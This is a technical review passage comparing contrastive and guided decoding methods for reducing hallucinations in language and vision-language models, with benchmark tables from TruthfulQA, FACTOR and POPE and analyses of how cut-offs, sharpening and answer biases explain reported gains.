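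The main experiments steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter pretrained Llama 2 models with the 7-billion-parameter pair. Judges marked whether each answer to TruthfulQA's open-ended questions was truthful and whether it was informative. In a separate version of the test, the model chooses among given answers.

| Model | Multiple choice | Truthful | Informative | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
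| 7B, chat | 55.9% | – | – | 81.3% |
| 13B, pretrained | 38.6% | 56.9% | 90.7% | 49.1% |
| 13B, proxy-tuned | 57.4% | 90.5% | 91.4% | 82.0% |
| 13B, directly tuned | 61.6% | 87.3% | 93.0% | 80.4% |
| 70B, pretrained | 42.3% | 60.0% | 93.6% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 59.2% | 92.3% | 92.8% | 85.1% |
| 70B, directly tuned | 68.3% | 85.8% | 93.8% | 79.6% |

On open questions, the proxy-tuned models were more truthful than the directly tuned ones, by 3.2 points at 13 billion parameters and 6.5 at 70 billion. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged may preserve its knowledge better. On multiple-choice questions, however, the directly tuned models scored higher, by 4.2 and 9.1 points respectively.

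Another possible explanation for the open-question result is that the proxy-tuned model inherited a style that suits this test from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, which supplies its tuning. That small model gave more answers that were both truthful and informative than the directly tuned 70-billion-parameter model (81.3% against 79.6%). Liu and colleagues' TriviaQA experiment also gives the knowledge explanation little support. They trained models of each size on the TriviaQA training questions, and direct tuning scored slightly higher than proxy-tuning at both 13 billion parameters (59.5% against 55.9%) and 70 billion (63.1% against 62.7%).

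The tokens that proxy-tuning strengthened most on TruthfulQA also suggest a change of style. They occurred in phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". In mathematics answers, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct.

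When Liu and colleagues multiplied the tuning term by factors from 0.2 to 2.0, truthfulness rose with the factor, but informativeness peaked at 0.4, probably because stronger tuning led the model to decline more questions. Stronger contrasts similarly reduced informative answers in Sun's experiment.

The difference between two weak models can also improve a stronger model's accuracy if one of the weak models is trained on relevant facts. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on news articles retrieved for a set of recent questions, then added the resulting change in its predictions to GPT-3.5's. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small model alone scored only 37.2%.

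Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used the same equation, which they called emulated fine-tuning, mainly to separate the effects of more pretraining and larger-scale instruction tuning. Researchers can keep the tuning term from a small model while enlarging the pretrained model, or do the reverse, and see which abilities change. Liu and colleagues cite that work as evidence that tuning affects style more than knowledge.

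Jin and colleagues' method allows a similar separation, because the chat model and the pretrained model can differ in size. These are the TriviaQA scores when the pretrained model chose the critical tokens.

| Chat model | 7B pretrained | 13B pretrained | 70B pretrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B | 72.4% | 75.6% | 80.4% |
| 13B | – | 79.9% | 84.9% |
| 70B | – | – | 88.0% |

Accuracy rises along each row, as we would expect if pretraining supplies the facts. But it rises by similar amounts down the columns, where the pretrained model stays the same. The chat model writes the text leading up to each fact and supplies any factual token that the classifier misses, so its knowledge still affects accuracy. We therefore can't treat either stage as the only source of facts or errors.

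### When one model's guidance makes another worse

Help from a second model can also fail. In *To Intervene or Not*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six datasets. A pretrained model wrote the answer, and a smaller instruction-tuned model chose the next token whenever the pretrained model's top choice had a probability below 0.4. This method, introduced in *Nudging*, does not subtract either model's predictions.

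Guidance from the small Qwen model lowered the scores of a larger Qwen model on every dataset, and its effect on the other families was mixed. Llama and Gemma guides succeeded more often, both within their own family and across families. Overlap between the models' plausible tokens didn't explain the difference. Gan and colleagues measured how often the guide's suggestion was among the pretrained model's top 50 tokens and found no significant correlation between that rate and performance on any dataset.

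How often the guide intervened was the best warning sign of poor results. Pairs in which the guide chose more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse, and the correlation was significant on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and the safety test XSTest. On GSM8K, for example, accuracy was 29% when Qwen guided Llama and chose 22% of the tokens, and 59% when Llama guided Gemma and chose 10%. The 20% figure is a rough rule, because these two pairs use different pretrained models and there were only nine pairs.

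Gan and colleagues' explanation is that both models tend to do poorly at the same places. After a poor suggestion from the guide, the pretrained model has to continue an unfamiliar text, which makes it uncertain again and triggers more poor suggestions. Simply limiting the guide to 15% of the tokens lowered accuracy in all four pairs they tested, so frequent intervention seems to be more a result of bad guidance than its cause.

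They proposed averaging the two models' probabilities, with more weight on whichever model is more confident. On the complete test sets this improved scores by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. (Their tables also disagree about the method's default settings. For Qwen guiding Llama on GSM8K, one gives 0.29 and another 0.12.)

The TruthfulQA results are the most relevant to factual errors. On 100 questions, the pretrained Llama model scored 0.58 alone and 0.51 with a smaller Llama guide. Uncertainty is therefore an unreliable signal for choosing which model supplies the next token. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, where the pretrained parent model helped, a rule based on uncertainty scored lower than the trained classifier in seven of eight comparisons.

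### Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate

In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) train a model to state falsehoods and subtract its predictions, rather than relying on the pretrained model to be wrong. They call this method Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD).

For TruthfulQA, the training data were 10,000 questions with false answers from HaluEval, a collection for which ChatGPT had rewritten correct material into plausible errors. For biographies, ChatGPT altered 3,500 true ones from Wikipedia, changing dates, jobs and places but not the person's name. In an appendix to the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues list the pretrained Llama 2 as the starting point for this training, which turns out to matter. The chat model itself stays unchanged, and the score for each token is

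beta log p_chat − log p_neg

where p_neg is the hallucinating model's distribution. Setting beta to 2, their choice for biographies, gives the ordinary contrast formula with alpha = 1. On TruthfulQA they set beta to 1, as in the rule of Li and colleagues, and used no cut-off.

The experiments tested several subtracted models on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the best answer gets the highest score. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers, and MC3 is how often a true answer scores above every false one.

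| Subtracted from the 7B Llama 2 chat model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.6 | 54.6 | 28.1 |
| The chat model with a prompt telling it to lie | 37.9 | 57.8 | 33.9 |
| The pretrained parent, untouched | 41.8 | 60.4 | 34.4 |
| A model trained on 294 real hallucinations | 39.2 | 59.3 | 33.1 |
| A model trained on 1,000 synthetic falsehoods | 39.1 | 57.6 | 30.7 |
| A model trained on 10,000 synthetic falsehoods | 46.3 | 69.1 | 41.3 |
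| A 1.3B model trained to hallucinate | 43.0 | 65.6 | 38.2 |

The third row is one of the few direct tests of subtracting the parent on a truthfulness benchmark. The subtraction produced nearly half of the full method's MC1 gain with no additional training. The conditions favoured subtracting a pretrained model, because the parent is much less truthful than the chat model on this test, with an MC1 of 28.7, and TruthfulQA's questions are written to elicit common misconceptions.

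Subtracting a model trained on falsehoods worked better than subtracting its untouched pretrained parent only when there were enough training examples. With 294 or 1,000 examples, it gave lower scores on all three measures. A little training may mostly teach the pretrained model to answer questions in the expected form. Subtracting it would then do less to favor that form, without yet doing much more to suppress falsehoods. Zhang and colleagues compare the models trained on falsehoods with each other and with plain decoding, but not with the parent.

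The type of falsehood mattered less. Training on hallucinated summaries or dialogues instead of question-answer pairs still gave MC1 scores of 45.2 and 46.2.

The gain was smaller for generated biographies. The share of facts that FActScore rated as supported rose from 63.8% to 66.3%, while the share of people the model wrote about instead of declining fell from 37.5% to 36.1%. GPT-4 compared 80 pairs of biographies for factuality and chose the contrasted one 32 times, the ordinary one 17 times, and neither 31 times. Zhang and colleagues did not try subtracting the unmodified parent model on this task, so it is unclear how much of the gain required a hallucinating model.

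They also trained the chat model directly on 3,500 true biographies. It then wrote about almost everyone it was asked about, and the share of supported facts fell to 28.7%. As in *FLAME*, training on true answers made the model less accurate, here mainly because it stopped declining to answer. Training a model to be subtracted doesn't carry this risk in the same way, because it doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the answer.

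### Harder negatives and a truthful partner

Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to make the hallucinating model's errors less tied to its particular training examples. They used the same HaluEval data but altered the numerical representation of each input slightly, in the direction that most increased the training loss. The model trained on both the original and altered inputs. The score for each token is

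log p_chat − lambda_neg log p_neg

with a plausibility cut-off. (They write lambda for this weight, which is unrelated to the mixing weight.)

The main gains over the plain chat model are 19.75 points on TruthfulQA's MC2 (from 54.60 to 74.35) and 12.71 points on FACTOR Expert (from 66.10% to 78.81%). FACTOR tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the true continuation of a text than to false ones. The gains over ICD are 5.27 and 10.17 points, respectively.

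The FACTOR Expert result is uncertain, partly because this part of the test has only 236 examples and the gain over the plain model amounts to 30 of them. Sheng and colleagues also trained the negative model on four selections of HaluEval and reported the best one for each benchmark. The question-answering data gave 78.81%, but the other three gave 66.10% to 69.91%, little or no better than plain decoding. On the two larger parts of FACTOR, with 1,036 and 2,994 examples, the best gains were 0.39 and 2.21 points.

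The ablation on TruthfulQA has a different problem. Without the altered inputs, MC2 falls from 74.35 to 69.08, which Sheng and colleagues attribute to the missing training step. But 69.08 is exactly Zhang and colleagues' published result, which used a subtraction weight of 1, while the 74.35 result used 1.6. The two scores also come from different parts of HaluEval. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the altered inputs from that of a stronger subtraction.

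A weight above 1 is larger than the contrast formula allows at any alpha. If the two models agree on a token's probability p, its score is proportional to p^(−0.6), which is higher for less probable tokens. For example, if both models give one token a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1, the scores are 1.14 and 3.98, so the less likely token ranks higher unless the cut-off removes it. In a multiple-choice test that adds up the token scores of each answer, every token on which the models agree adds a positive amount, which favours longer answers. Sheng and colleagues did not test for this effect.

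Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate is not guaranteed to remove hallucinations. When the negative model was trained on random alterations instead of carefully chosen ones, subtracting it lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia part of FACTOR to 38.9%, compared with 57.0% for the plain chat model.

Sheng and colleagues also scored open-ended answers to TruthfulQA. With their method, 68.1% of answers were truthful, compared with 62.9% for ICD, and the refusal rates were about the same. They report no result for the plain chat model on this task, so we can't tell whether either method reduced false answers in generated text.

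Comparator-driven Decoding, by Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, adds a second helper. One model learns from false answers and another from true answers to the same instructions, and the final probability is proportional to

p_chat × p_true^b / p_neg^g

where b and g set the strength of each. Both helpers start from the pretrained Llama 2. Their training data are 30,000 HaluEval examples covering questions, dialogues and summaries, plus 10,000 general instructions. Each helper has four LoRA adapters, with a routing rule that weights them according to the kind of instruction.

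Yang and colleagues removed each helper in turn. The columns give MC1 on TruthfulQA, F1 for recognising hallucinated replies in dialogue, and BERTScore for news summaries, which measures how closely they match the meaning of a reference.

| Version | TruthfulQA | Recognising hallucinations | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model alone | 37.6 | 51.6 | 82.5 |
| Both helpers | 50.7 | 65.8 | 86.4 |
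| Truthful helper only | 39.5 | 62.1 | 85.0 |
| Hallucinating helper only | 48.4 | 54.6 | 83.2 |

Subtracting the hallucinating model accounts for nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA. On the other two tasks, adding the truthful model helped more. Those tasks provide a dialogue or a document, and training on correct examples may teach the model to use it. If so, the large TruthfulQA gains from subtraction may not extend to reducing faithfulness errors.

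### What the two kinds of subtraction remove

Because the hallucinating models start from the pretrained parent, subtracting one also subtracts the parent. Let T be the change that chat training made to a token's log-probability, and H the change that training on falsehoods made to the parent's. The contrast then adds the following to the chat model's own log-probability:

| Subtracted model | Amount added |
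| --- | --- |
| Pretrained parent | alpha × T |
| Parent trained to hallucinate | alpha × (T − H) |
| Chat model trained to hallucinate | −alpha × H |

In the last row, H is the change that the same training makes to the chat model. Subtracting the parent amplifies everything chat training did. Subtracting a parent trained to hallucinate also steers the output away from the falsehoods. Only subtracting a chat model trained to hallucinate leaves out the effects of chat training, because both models share them and they cancel.

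Yang and colleagues trained the hallucinating helper from the chat model instead of the parent, while keeping the truthful helper. MC1 was 48.4, compared with 50.7 when the hallucinating helper started from the parent, so most of the gain remained without subtracting the parent. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the untouched parent supplied nearly half of the gain, which might suggest that it plays a larger role. The two results are compatible if amplifying chat training and opposing falsehoods correct many of the same answers.

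Starting from the chat model should also protect facts that chat training has weakened. In the earlier invented example, the chat model gave the correct token a probability of 0.6 and a wrong one 0.3, and subtracting the parent with alpha = 1 made the wrong token score higher. Subtracting a model trained to hallucinate instead can make the correct token score higher, but only if that model makes the same mistake as the chat model.

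| Subtracted model | Its probability for the correct token | Its probability for the wrong token | Contrasted score, correct | Contrasted score, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Hallucinating model, same mistake | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Hallucinating model, different mistake | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

In the last row, the negative model favours some third answer. The contrast steers the chat model away from that answer, which the chat model was unlikely to give anyway, and still promotes the wrong one. Karras and colleagues' experiments with damaged image generators also showed that the negative model's faults need to match those of the model it is meant to correct.

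A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this idea some support. Training on 294 of the chat model's own wrong answers, identified by hand, worked at least as well as training on 1,000 synthetic falsehoods. A chat model's real errors are apparently better training material than invented ones, though 294 were too few to improve on the original chat model.

Subtracting a deliberately worsened model also helps less on ordinary factual questions than on TruthfulQA. Jin and colleagues tested ICD on the same six combinations of model and dataset as the parent contrast. It raised the score every time, but only by 0.2 to 1.7 points, and in five of the six it scored lower than letting the parent choose the critical tokens. Sheng and colleagues report larger gains for ICD on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, from 46.5% to 50.9% on TriviaQA and from 23.5% to 26.2% on NQ. They required replies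 to match the reference answer exactly, so a change in how the model phrases its answers could account for part of the difference.

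## Fluency costs and gains that are not fewer hallucinations

The contrast can raise a model's score on a hallucination test without making the model better at separating true statements from false ones. It may only make sampling less random, which the plausibility cut-off may also do by itself. Or it may push every answer in one direction, on a test where that direction happens to help. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on vision-language models, in which the subtracted prediction comes from the same model given a degraded image or a misleading instruction. The findings that follow from the formula also hold when the subtracted prediction comes from a pretrained parent, but those that depend on the effect of the degraded input may not.

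### Subtraction that only lowers the temperature

If the subtracted model gives every candidate the same probability, its log-probability is a constant that cancels, and the contrast formula reduces to (1 + alpha) log p_ft. Sampling from this is the same as sampling from the fine-tuned model at a temperature of 1 / (1 + alpha). With alpha = 1, the temperature is 0.5, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The chance that two samples pick the same word rises from 38% to 50%. Unlikely words become rarer, including some that would have been errors, but a user could get the same effect by lowering the temperature, without running a second model.

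The subtracted prediction doesn't have to be completely flat. If log p_ref equals c × log p_ft plus a constant, the contrast raises p_ft to the power 1 + alpha (1 − c).

| Subtracted prediction | c | Power at alpha = 1 | Equivalent temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Somewhat flatter than the fine-tuned one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sharper than the fine-tuned one | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

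O'Brien and Lewis intended the 1 + alpha weight to keep the contrast separate from the sampling temperature, but it does so only when the two predictions are about equally sharp. The original rule of Li and colleagues has no extra weight, so subtracting a flat distribution leaves the favoured model's probabilities unchanged. When the subtracted model is the pretrained parent, the effect depends on whether fine-tuning made the model more or less confident, which can vary from token to token.

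Sharpening can also change multiple-choice scores. If a question has one true answer at probability 0.5 and two false ones at 0.25 each, squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises the true answer's share from 50% to 67% without changing the ranking. If the answer at 0.5 is false and the other two are true, the combined share of the true answers falls from 50% to 33%. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that sharpness partly explains why different layer contrasts do well on different TruthfulQA scores. DoLa, the method that subtracts an earlier layer, concentrates probability on one answer. This suits MC1, while flatter distributions suit MC2 and MC3.

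Raising every probability to the same positive power doesn't change which token is most probable, so it doesn't affect greedy decoding at any single step. Comparing a contrastive method with greedy decoding therefore tests the contrast much better than comparing it with ordinary sampling.

### The cut-off by itself

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, give an example in which the cut-off alone, without any subtraction, eliminates a model's wrong answers. Asked whether a picture contains a cell phone, the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 gives "No", the correct answer, a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Ordinary sampling therefore returns "Yes" about one time in eleven. A cut-off of one tenth of the top probability sets the threshold at 9.1%, which removes "Yes", so the model always answers this question correctly.

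They then measured this effect on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. They tested three models at three levels of difficulty, using pictures from the GQA dataset. Compared with plain sampling, adding only the cut-off raised accuracy by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Leng and colleagues' method, which uses the cut-off and also subtracts the prediction from a noisy image, raised it by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

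Averaged over the nine comparisons, the cut-off accounts for about 70% of the gain, not nearly all of it as Yin and colleagues conclude. The full method beat the cut-off alone in all nine, though by only 0.1 points in three. Their conclusion fits two other methods better. One subtracts a prediction made under a misleading instruction and never beat the cut-off alone. The other, Self-Introspective Decoding, subtracts a prediction made with only the least useful parts of the image and beat the cut-off alone once.

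The subtraction looks worse in free descriptions. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues had three models describe 500 photographs. The figures are the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the photograph. Both contrasts use alpha = 1, and every cut-off is 0.1.

| Decoding | LLaVA 1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
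| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cut-off | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Cut-off and noisy-image contrast | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cut-off and reduced-image contrast | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. Adding the noisy-image subtraction to the cut-off undid most or all of the cut-off's benefit. Comparing only the first and third rows for Qwen2.5-VL would make the contrast look modestly successful.

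The usual cut-off makes long texts only a little more like greedy ones. Bendre and colleagues measured how much the vocabulary of sampled answers overlaps with that of greedy ones. For LLaVA, the overlap was 0.34 without a cut-off, 0.41 with a cut-off of one tenth, and 0.97 when only the top token was allowed. Removing the least likely words seems to prevent a good share of the errors while keeping the text quite different from the greedy version.

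*Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) separated the two parts in the other order. With ordinary sampling, 54.1% of LLaVA's descriptions mentioned an absent object. Subtracting the noisy-image prediction without a cut-off lowered this to 53.4%, and adding the cut-off lowered it to 51.8%.

Contrast sometimes beats greedy decoding. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Summary-Guided Decoding* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that contrasting with a misleading instruction reduced LLaVA's hallucination rate from 51.5% under greedy decoding to 45.5%. M3ID, which subtracts the prediction made without any image, reduced it to 44.5%. The descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present. On InstructBLIP, the two methods raised the rate from 49.0% to 60.5% and 68.0% respectively, although M3ID was run with settings published for LLaVA. With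 200 pictures, each rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the reductions are suggestive, but the increases are hard to attribute to chance.

### A push towards "Yes"

On a yes-or-no question, everything depends on the margin m, the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". The contrast changes it to

m_ft + alpha × (m_ft − m_ref)

If the difference in the brackets is the same for every question, the contrast only adds a constant, which moves the point at which the model switches from "No" to "Yes" but carries no information about any particular picture.

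The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "Yes", but models often answer "Yes" less than half the time. Yin and colleagues compared two parts of the test, one where LLaVA leaned towards "No" and one where it leaned slightly towards "Yes". They also invented two deliberately useless methods. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are close.

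| Decoding (all greedy) | Leaning "No": accuracy | "Yes" answers | Leaning "Yes": accuracy | "Yes" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No contrast | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy-image contrast | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| Reduced-image contrast | 87.9% | 42.3% | 79.9% | 57.8% |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6% | 40.2% | 80.5% | 55.9% |
| "Yes" when the two are close | 89.6% | 44.2% | 76.4% | 65.9% |

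Every method raised accuracy where the model had answered "No" too often and lowered it where the model had answered "Yes" too often. The best score in the first column came from a rule that does not process the image again.

Subtracting the noisy image's predictions pushes the model toward "Yes" because the model mostly answers "No" when given only that image, with "Yes" making up 28.2% of its answers on the first part of the test. In an example from Yin and colleagues, the model wrongly counts four uncut fruits in a clean picture, then three, two and none as they add noise. The noise therefore hides objects from the model, whereas the method's rationale requires noise to make the model invent them. After the subtraction, the model still counts four fruits.

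The useless methods show that pushing answers towards "Yes" is enough to produce such gains, but they don't rule out that the contrast also does something else. A method could push every answer towards "Yes" and still push harder when "Yes" is correct.

### Whether the adjustment tells real objects from invented ones

Bendre and colleagues tested for this directly in LLaVA. From 9,000 POPE questions, they selected those the model answered "Yes", which gave about 3,450 correct answers and about 260 hallucinations. For each question, they measured how far the contrast moved the margin. If the contrast works as intended, it should move the hallucinations towards "No" without moving the correct answers.

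| Subtracted prediction | Selectivity | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "Yes" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy image | 0.52 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Misleading instruction | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Reduced image | 0.69 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

Selectivity is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination moves further from "Yes" than a randomly chosen correct answer does, so 0.5 means no selectivity. The noisy image has essentially none. The misleading instruction moves most hallucinations away from "Yes", but the shift is far too small, because half of the "Yes" answers had a margin above 3.16. The reduced image is somewhat selective but pushes both hallucinations and correct answers towards "Yes".

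A score near 0.5 could also mean the test is insensitive. To check, the researchers built an artificial shift from a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the object is present. This shift scored about 0.89. They also mixed a weak selective signal into each method's real shifts and found that the test could detect signals 9 to 24 times smaller than those shifts.

The classifier also suggests a reason for the failure. Information about whether an object is present is available by the eighth of LLaVA's 32 layers, so a selective correction is possible in principle. But the degraded pass contains much of the same information, and the subtraction cancels whatever both passes share.

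Another control replaces the shift with one constant for all 9,000 questions. Ordinary greedy decoding scored 85.5%, while the noisy-image, misleading-instruction and reduced-image contrasts scored 85.0%, 85.0% and 85.9%. Adding 0.84 to every margin gave 86.9%, a slightly inflated score because 0.84 was the best of many values tried on the same questions. A fairer comparison uses each method's own average shift as the constant. This lowered the misleading-instruction score by 0.1 points but raised the noisy-image score to 86.5% and the reduced-image score to 86.4%, so varying the shift between questions had lowered the scores of those two methods.

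For free descriptions, Bendre and colleagues measured how much the contrast adds to each object word's logit. Among the words the models wrote, all three methods raised the logits of more hallucinated objects than they lowered, in all three models. Words the contrast raises are more likely to be written, which weakens this evidence, so they repeated the count for the ten highest-scoring candidates at each step, written or not. In seven of the nine combinations of method and model, the logits of most real objects and most hallucinated ones moved in the same direction.

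Counting the directions of the adjustments can still mislead, because adding a constant to all the logits can change these directions without changing the probabilities. The difference between the average adjustments to real and hallucinated objects matters more. It was less than 0.1 for the noisy image and the misleading instruction. The reduced image favoured real objects by 0.34 to 0.70 in all three models, which looks like a small but real preference, though not enough to beat greedy decoding.

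Finally, they kept the cut-off and replaced the contrast with random numbers of about the same average and spread. The share of LLaVA's descriptions with an absent object was 51.4% with the noise, compared with 57.2% for the noisy-image contrast it replaced. For the reduced image the figures were 51.5% and 51.8%. The noise was mild, so this is close to sampling with the cut-off alone, and the result is about what that method achieved. Both descriptions of the problem lead to the same place: in these tests the noisy-image subtraction added errors. (The automatic scorer recognises only 80 kinds of object, and the layer-by-layer analysis covers one model.)

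### What carries over to a pretrained parent

The temperature effect, the effect of the cut-off and the constant push follow from the arithmetic, so they could affect any experiment that subtracts a parent. Cut-offs are also standard in such experiments. For example, *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) uses one when it contrasts a preference-trained model with its reference model. The risk differs among the experiments already described. Heisler and colleagues compared their LoRA contrast with greedy decoding, and neither sharpening nor a cut-off should lift a model above its own greedy accuracy, so the six-point gain in mathematics needs another explanation. By contrast, the cut-off probably explains part of Language-Contrastive Decoding's gain over sampling on image descriptions.

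The direction of the push does not carry over from noisy images to pretrained parents. A noisy image favours "Yes" because noise hides objects. A pretrained parent has no such tendency in text, but it will have others. It may prefer the first option in a list, or hardly ever refuse, and the contrast then pushes every answer away from the first option or towards refusal. Sun's result on TruthfulQA, where false answers became rarer but useful true ones didn't become more common, looks like a push of this kind. It would be easy to run the constant-shift control on this result by averaging the difference between the two models over all the questions, adding that average everywhere, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

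Cancellation is likely to be a bigger problem when the contrast is with a pretrained parent than with a model given a noisy image. The noise removes some of the information needed to answer, whereas the parent gets the same question and has most of the same knowledge, since the fine-tuned model inherited it. A fact that both models predict equally strongly contributes nothing to the difference between their predictions.

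Text-only tests of DoLa show a similar pattern, although DoLa subtracts the predictions of an earlier layer of the same model. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested DoLa on models outside the Llama 1 family used in the original paper. Some scores fell slightly below the baseline for Qwen 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. The correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA also began to gain probability at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer could barely separate them.

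### Grammar, rare words and knowing when to stop

Chen and colleagues argue that subtraction damages fluency because the degraded model can still produce grammatical text, so it gives words such as "the" and "of" high probabilities and the subtraction penalises them. This is only partly right. With the 1 + alpha weight, a word to which both models give the same probability keeps its score, and it falls relative to another word only if that word's score rises.

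Suppose both models give "the" a probability of 0.60, while "striped" has 0.10 under the favoured model and 0.02 under the other. At alpha = 1 the scores are 0.60 and 0.50, so greedy decoding still picks "the". If these are the only candidates, though, the chance of sampling "the" drops from 86% to 55%. At alpha = 1.2 "striped" scores 0.69, so greedy decoding picks it instead, and the sentence may no longer be grammatical.

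Chen and colleagues derive a condition for such a reversal. If the favoured model gives one token a higher logit than another, the contrast reverses their order only when the subtracted model's logit gap is in the same direction and more than (1 + alpha) / alpha times as large. The threshold is six times at alpha = 0.2, three times at 0.5 and twice at 1. Where the two models have closely matching gaps on a grammatical choice, no contrast strength can reverse the order. The risk is greatest where the subtracted model favours the ordinary word much more strongly than the favoured model does.

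The cut-off guards against the other danger, rare words with tiny subtracted probabilities, but it also removes unusual words that would have been fine.

The measured losses vary widely. On LLaVA's image descriptions, Chen and colleagues found that the noisy-image contrast lowered BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human captions, from 0.094 to 0.054. GPT-5's rating of the descriptions fell from 0.920 to 0.860. But in the original text-only experiments by Li and colleagues, human judges found the contrasted text at least as fluent as ordinary samples. Min and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the text quality of fixed-length LLaVA descriptions from 1 to 5.

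| Decoding | Quality, 64 tokens | Quality, 256 tokens | Absent object mentioned, 64 tokens | Absent object mentioned, 256 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 4.97 | 4.46 | 27.0% | 67.5% |
| Noisy-image contrast | 4.93 | 4.53 | 24.0% | 82.5% |
| M3ID | 4.85 | 2.39 | 20.5% | 62.0% |

The noisy-image contrast did not hurt fluency here, but it made hallucination much more common in the long descriptions. M3ID, which increases its contrast as the text gets longer, reduced hallucination by 5.5 points, but quality collapsed.

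M3ID strengthens its contrast as a description gets longer, which responds to a real problem. Min and colleagues found that the longer a description gets, the more the model's prediction resembles the one it would make with no image, so a contrast of fixed strength has less and less effect. M3ID's long descriptions suggest that multiplying this shrinking difference mostly multiplies noise. The same remedy may therefore not help chat models, which also become more like their parent models as an answer goes on.

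A stronger contrast can also increase hallucination. In Chen and colleagues' tests of the noisy-image method, 16.2% of the objects mentioned were absent from the image when alpha was 1, and 24.3% were absent when alpha was 1.5.

The most striking failure was that answers sometimes did not end. With the noisy-image contrast, the newer Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters produced malformed output, such as endless loops of foreign-language tokens, for 12.8% of questions in the POPE test and 69.2% in the MME test. The 4-billion-parameter version produced almost none. Chen and colleagues say that the subtraction pushed the token that ends an answer below the cut-off. That can't fully explain the failure, because the standard cut-off depends only on the favoured model's probabilities, which the subtraction doesn't change. A software fault is also possible.

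With a pretrained parent, the contrast would probably cause the opposite error and end answers too soon. A parent trained on web text is less likely to stop after one answer, and fine-tuning makes stopping more likely. The contrast amplifies that change, so answers should end sooner, which may be why Heisler and colleagues' mathematics answers became shorter. In long factual answers, ending sooner also means fewer claims, so the number of hallucinations could fall even if the share of claims that are false stays the same.

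I expect contrasting with the pretrained model to harm grammar less than contrasting with predictions from a noisy image, because the pretrained and fine-tuned models make similar predictions for most words.

### Contrasting less, or elsewhere

If grammar suffers because the contrast is applied to every word, one remedy is to apply it to fewer. Min and colleagues found that predictions with and without the image differ most for nouns, names and adjectives, and hardly at all for auxiliary verbs and particles. Their method intervenes only on nouns, names, adjectives and numbers, and does so without subtracting one prediction from another. After each sentence, it summarises the description so far, and it predicts these words from the picture and the summary so that a long text can't outweigh the picture.

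| Words affected | Absent object mentioned | Present objects found | Text quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (greedy) | 51.5% | 79.1% | 4.90 |
| Image-related words | 43.0% | 79.1% | 4.84 |
| All words | 39.0% | 75.8% | 4.06 |

Restricting the method kept about two thirds of the reduction in hallucination and nearly all of the quality. This is one of the few comparisons in which a method beats greedy decoding without finding fewer real objects. However, when descriptions were forced to 256 tokens, quality still fell to 3.75, against 4.46 for greedy decoding. In a contrast between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained parent, the classifier that Jin and colleagues trained to find fact-bearing tokens could be used to select where to subtract. This would avoid harming the grammar, but it would concentrate the contrast on the tokens where fine-tuning may have overwritten a correct fact.

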